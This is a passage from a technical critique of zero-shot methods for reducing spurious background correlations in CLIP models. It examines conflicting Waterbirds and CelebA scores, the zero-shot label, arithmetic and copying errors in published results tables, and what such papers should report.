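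The largest disagreement is over TIE* with ViT-L/14, which scores 61.6% in one paper and 39.1% in the other. The higher figure also appears in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' paper and in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026), but these are probably not independent confirmations. Both papers match Lu and colleagues' worst-group and average accuracies to two decimals, for TIE* and for plain prompts, so they seem to have copied the numbers. That would leave only one measurement behind each figure.

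A different version of the dataset is probably not the cause. All six Waterbirds scores that Lu and colleagues report for TIE and TIE* with CLIP models correspond to whole numbers of correct answers in the standard groups, and *SAGE* cites Sagawa and colleagues' original dataset.

A difference in checkpoints is a more plausible explanation, but the scores are probably too close for that. According to Yalavarthi and colleagues, this line of work uses a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, and *SAGE* may have used OpenAI's model of the same size. However, Lu and colleagues report 45.2% for RoboShot with their ViT-L/14, only three points from the result in *SAGE*, and the plain-prompt scores differ by four points.

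The constant λ is another possible source of error, because the formula doesn't specify which images to average over. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that TIE's public code uses the benchmark's training images. Averaging over test images instead should make little difference. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in $h \cdot v_a$ between the two classes on the same background, so the mix of birds should hardly affect the average. But using each image's own value of $h \cdot v_a$ instead of the average would be a different method, close to RoboShot's removal step.

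Different prompts are the most likely explanation. Lu and colleagues tried nine wordings of the background for TIE* with ViT-L/14 and obtained worst-group accuracies from 45.9% to 65.3%. The bare words "fluid" and "ground" gave the lowest accuracy, and "a photo with" followed by specific terms such as "lake" and "grassland" gave the highest. None of the nine gave an accuracy as low as 39.1%, but the class prompts, which determine $d$, may also have differed. Running both implementations with identical prompts and weights would settle the question.

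### What counts as zero-shot

All these methods are described in their papers as zero-shot, but the label is debatable for DAT. On Waterbirds, it uses 56 reference images per group from the training split, 224 in total, including every training image of a waterbird on land.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues defend the label by arguing that DAT never updates the model and uses the reference images only to describe the shape of each group. They add that its competitors also use extra resources. TIE's code takes its constants from the training split, and PerceptionCLIP can use a language model and large-scale image retrieval. An optional extension of RoboShot learns a projection from unlabelled training images and a small labelled validation set.

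The labelled images help decide DAT's output, although the defence is correct that DAT trains nothing. DAT divides the similarity to each group prompt by $D^{\lambda}$, where $D$ measures how isolated the image is from that group's references and λ is a strength setting unrelated to TIE's constant. On Waterbirds, λ is 10. A similarity of 0.26 is 8% higher than one of 0.24, but a $D$ that is 0.8% larger cancels this advantage. With this setting, DAT probably works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the labelled examples most similar to it.

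DAT's strength setting is chosen separately for each dataset, at 10 on Waterbirds and 1 on CelebA, while DAT* uses 1 on both. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues criticise TIE for needing dataset-specific scaling, and the same objection applies to DAT.

Yalavarthi and colleagues object that both versions of TIE need additional data, and they list each method's requirements next to its scores. They list none for their own method, DIAL, which removes background directions from the image embedding. However, DIAL finds those directions with a sparse autoencoder that must first be trained on other images, in this case a public collection of captioned photographs. SegDebias similarly relies on a pretrained detector and segmentation model. These tools need no labels from the user, so they are a smaller burden than DAT's reference images, but they add information that plain CLIP lacks.

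With ViT-L/14, TIE, which uses true background labels, has a worst-group accuracy of 78.8%, while TIE*, which doesn't, has 61.6%. Someone with unlabelled wildlife photographs can only use TIE*. As a middle option, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise backgrounds from 1,000 labelled training images, and its predictions raised worst-group accuracy with ViT-B/32 almost as much as the true labels did.

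A fair comparison would use the same checkpoint, class prompts and test images for every method, and would also give every method the same information:

- **No labels.** The baseline for RoboShot, TIE* and SegDebias is plain prompts with several templates.
- **Known test backgrounds.** If TIE receives the background of each image, a method based on group prompts should receive it too, and compare only the two prompts that name that background.
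- **Labelled reference images.** DAT should compete with a single threshold chosen on the same 224 images, and with a linear classifier trained on them.

The last of these baselines could be hard to beat. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, a single better threshold would raise the worst-group accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images from 34% to about 67%. Final layers trained with group labels on ViT encoders reached 86% to 93%, while DAT reached 83.3% with ViT-L/14.

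### Checking a results table

The simplest check is to subtract the worst-group accuracy from the average and compare the result with the stated gap. Several published rows fail it:

| Source | Row | Worst group | Average | Stated gap | Correct gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | RoboShot, ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 69.60 | 96.05 | 42.45 | 26.45 |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | DAT, ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 83.33 | 89.57 | 6.42 | 6.24 |
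| Adila and colleagues | RoboShot, ViT-B/32, Waterbirds | 54.4 | 82.0 | 28.6 | 27.6 |
| Wu and Cai | Background replaced by noise, Waterbirds | 33.9 | 60.2 | 18.3 | 26.3 |

The first row is the most misleading. Lu and colleagues give 26.61% for the worst group and 69.06% for the average, which do differ by 42.45 points. Both numbers seem to have been miscopied into the later table. RoboShot lowered the worst-group accuracy of ResNet-50 from 35.36% to 26.61%, but a reader of that table would conclude that RoboShot nearly doubled it.

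Copying errors can also pass this check. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, Yalavarthi and colleagues list the same scores for TIE* as for TIE, 84.60% and 86.17%, but Lu and colleagues reported 81.98% and 84.27% for TIE*. Important baselines are therefore worth checking in the original paper. Exact repeats within a table are also worth asking the authors about. In Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' CelebA results, DAT* has a worst-group accuracy of 78.53% with both ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50, and DAT has an average of 87.09% with both. These repeats could be coincidences, but that would be surprising.

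The next check is whether the average fell, because the gap between average and worst-group accuracy can shrink even when the model gets worse. With ALIGN on Waterbirds, RoboShot narrowed the gap from 21.7 to 9.9 points, but worst-group accuracy fell by 9 points and the average by 21. SegDebias narrowed the gap for ViT-B/32 by 16.7 points, and nearly half of that came from an 8-point drop in the average.

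This check depends on how the average is calculated. For RoboShot with ViT-L/14, Adila et al. and Lu et al. both report a worst-group accuracy of 45.2%, but their averages are 79.9% and 64.4%, respectively. The same predictions could produce both averages if Adila et al. weighted each group by its share of the training set and Lu et al. by its share of the test set.

Readers may also be able to check an author's explanation for a lower average. Wu and Cai attribute a drop on CelebA to blond women, who they say make up 49% of the test set. In the standard test set, blond women make up 12% and non-blond women make up 49%.

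A method can change which group is worst, so worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show which groups the method helps and which it harms. With ResNet-50, the plain-prompt score of 35.36% matches a whole number of correct images only in a waterbird group, while RoboShot's 26.61% does so only in a landbird group. Every landbird group scored at least 35.36% with plain prompts, so RoboShot lowered accuracy in that group by at least 8.75 points. With ViT-L/14, the worst group is a waterbird group under TIE and a landbird group under TIE*.

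Readers should then compare the gain with what rewording the plain prompt achieves. In *SAGE*, TIE* raises ViT-L/14 from 27.6% to 39.1%, but a randomly chosen template averages 39.6% without any repair, so this result gives no reason to use TIE*. DAT's gain with the same architecture, from 31.9% to 83.3%, is far larger than the effect of changing templates, so the doubt there is about the labelled images. On CelebA with ViT-B/32, DAT scores 78.5%, slightly below the 78.9% from plain prompts.

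It also helps to compare the method with any simpler version tested in the same paper. SegDebias raised OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds. Pasting the bird onto random noise, without adjusting the noise to the prompts, already gave 64.3%, which is 19 of the 26 points. Masking out the background gave 56.5%. The many errors that remain without scenery must come from the threshold, the birds or the unnatural images.

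### What a report should state

A paper that claims a higher worst-group accuracy should give:

- the checkpoint, including its training data, and the exact class and background prompts
- every image the method used apart from the one it was classifying, with the split and the labels
- how the authors chose each constant, and on which images
- the accuracy and size of every group, before and after, and the weights behind the average
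- which baseline figures the authors measured and which they copied
- the plain-prompt score with several templates, and with the best threshold if the method had labelled images
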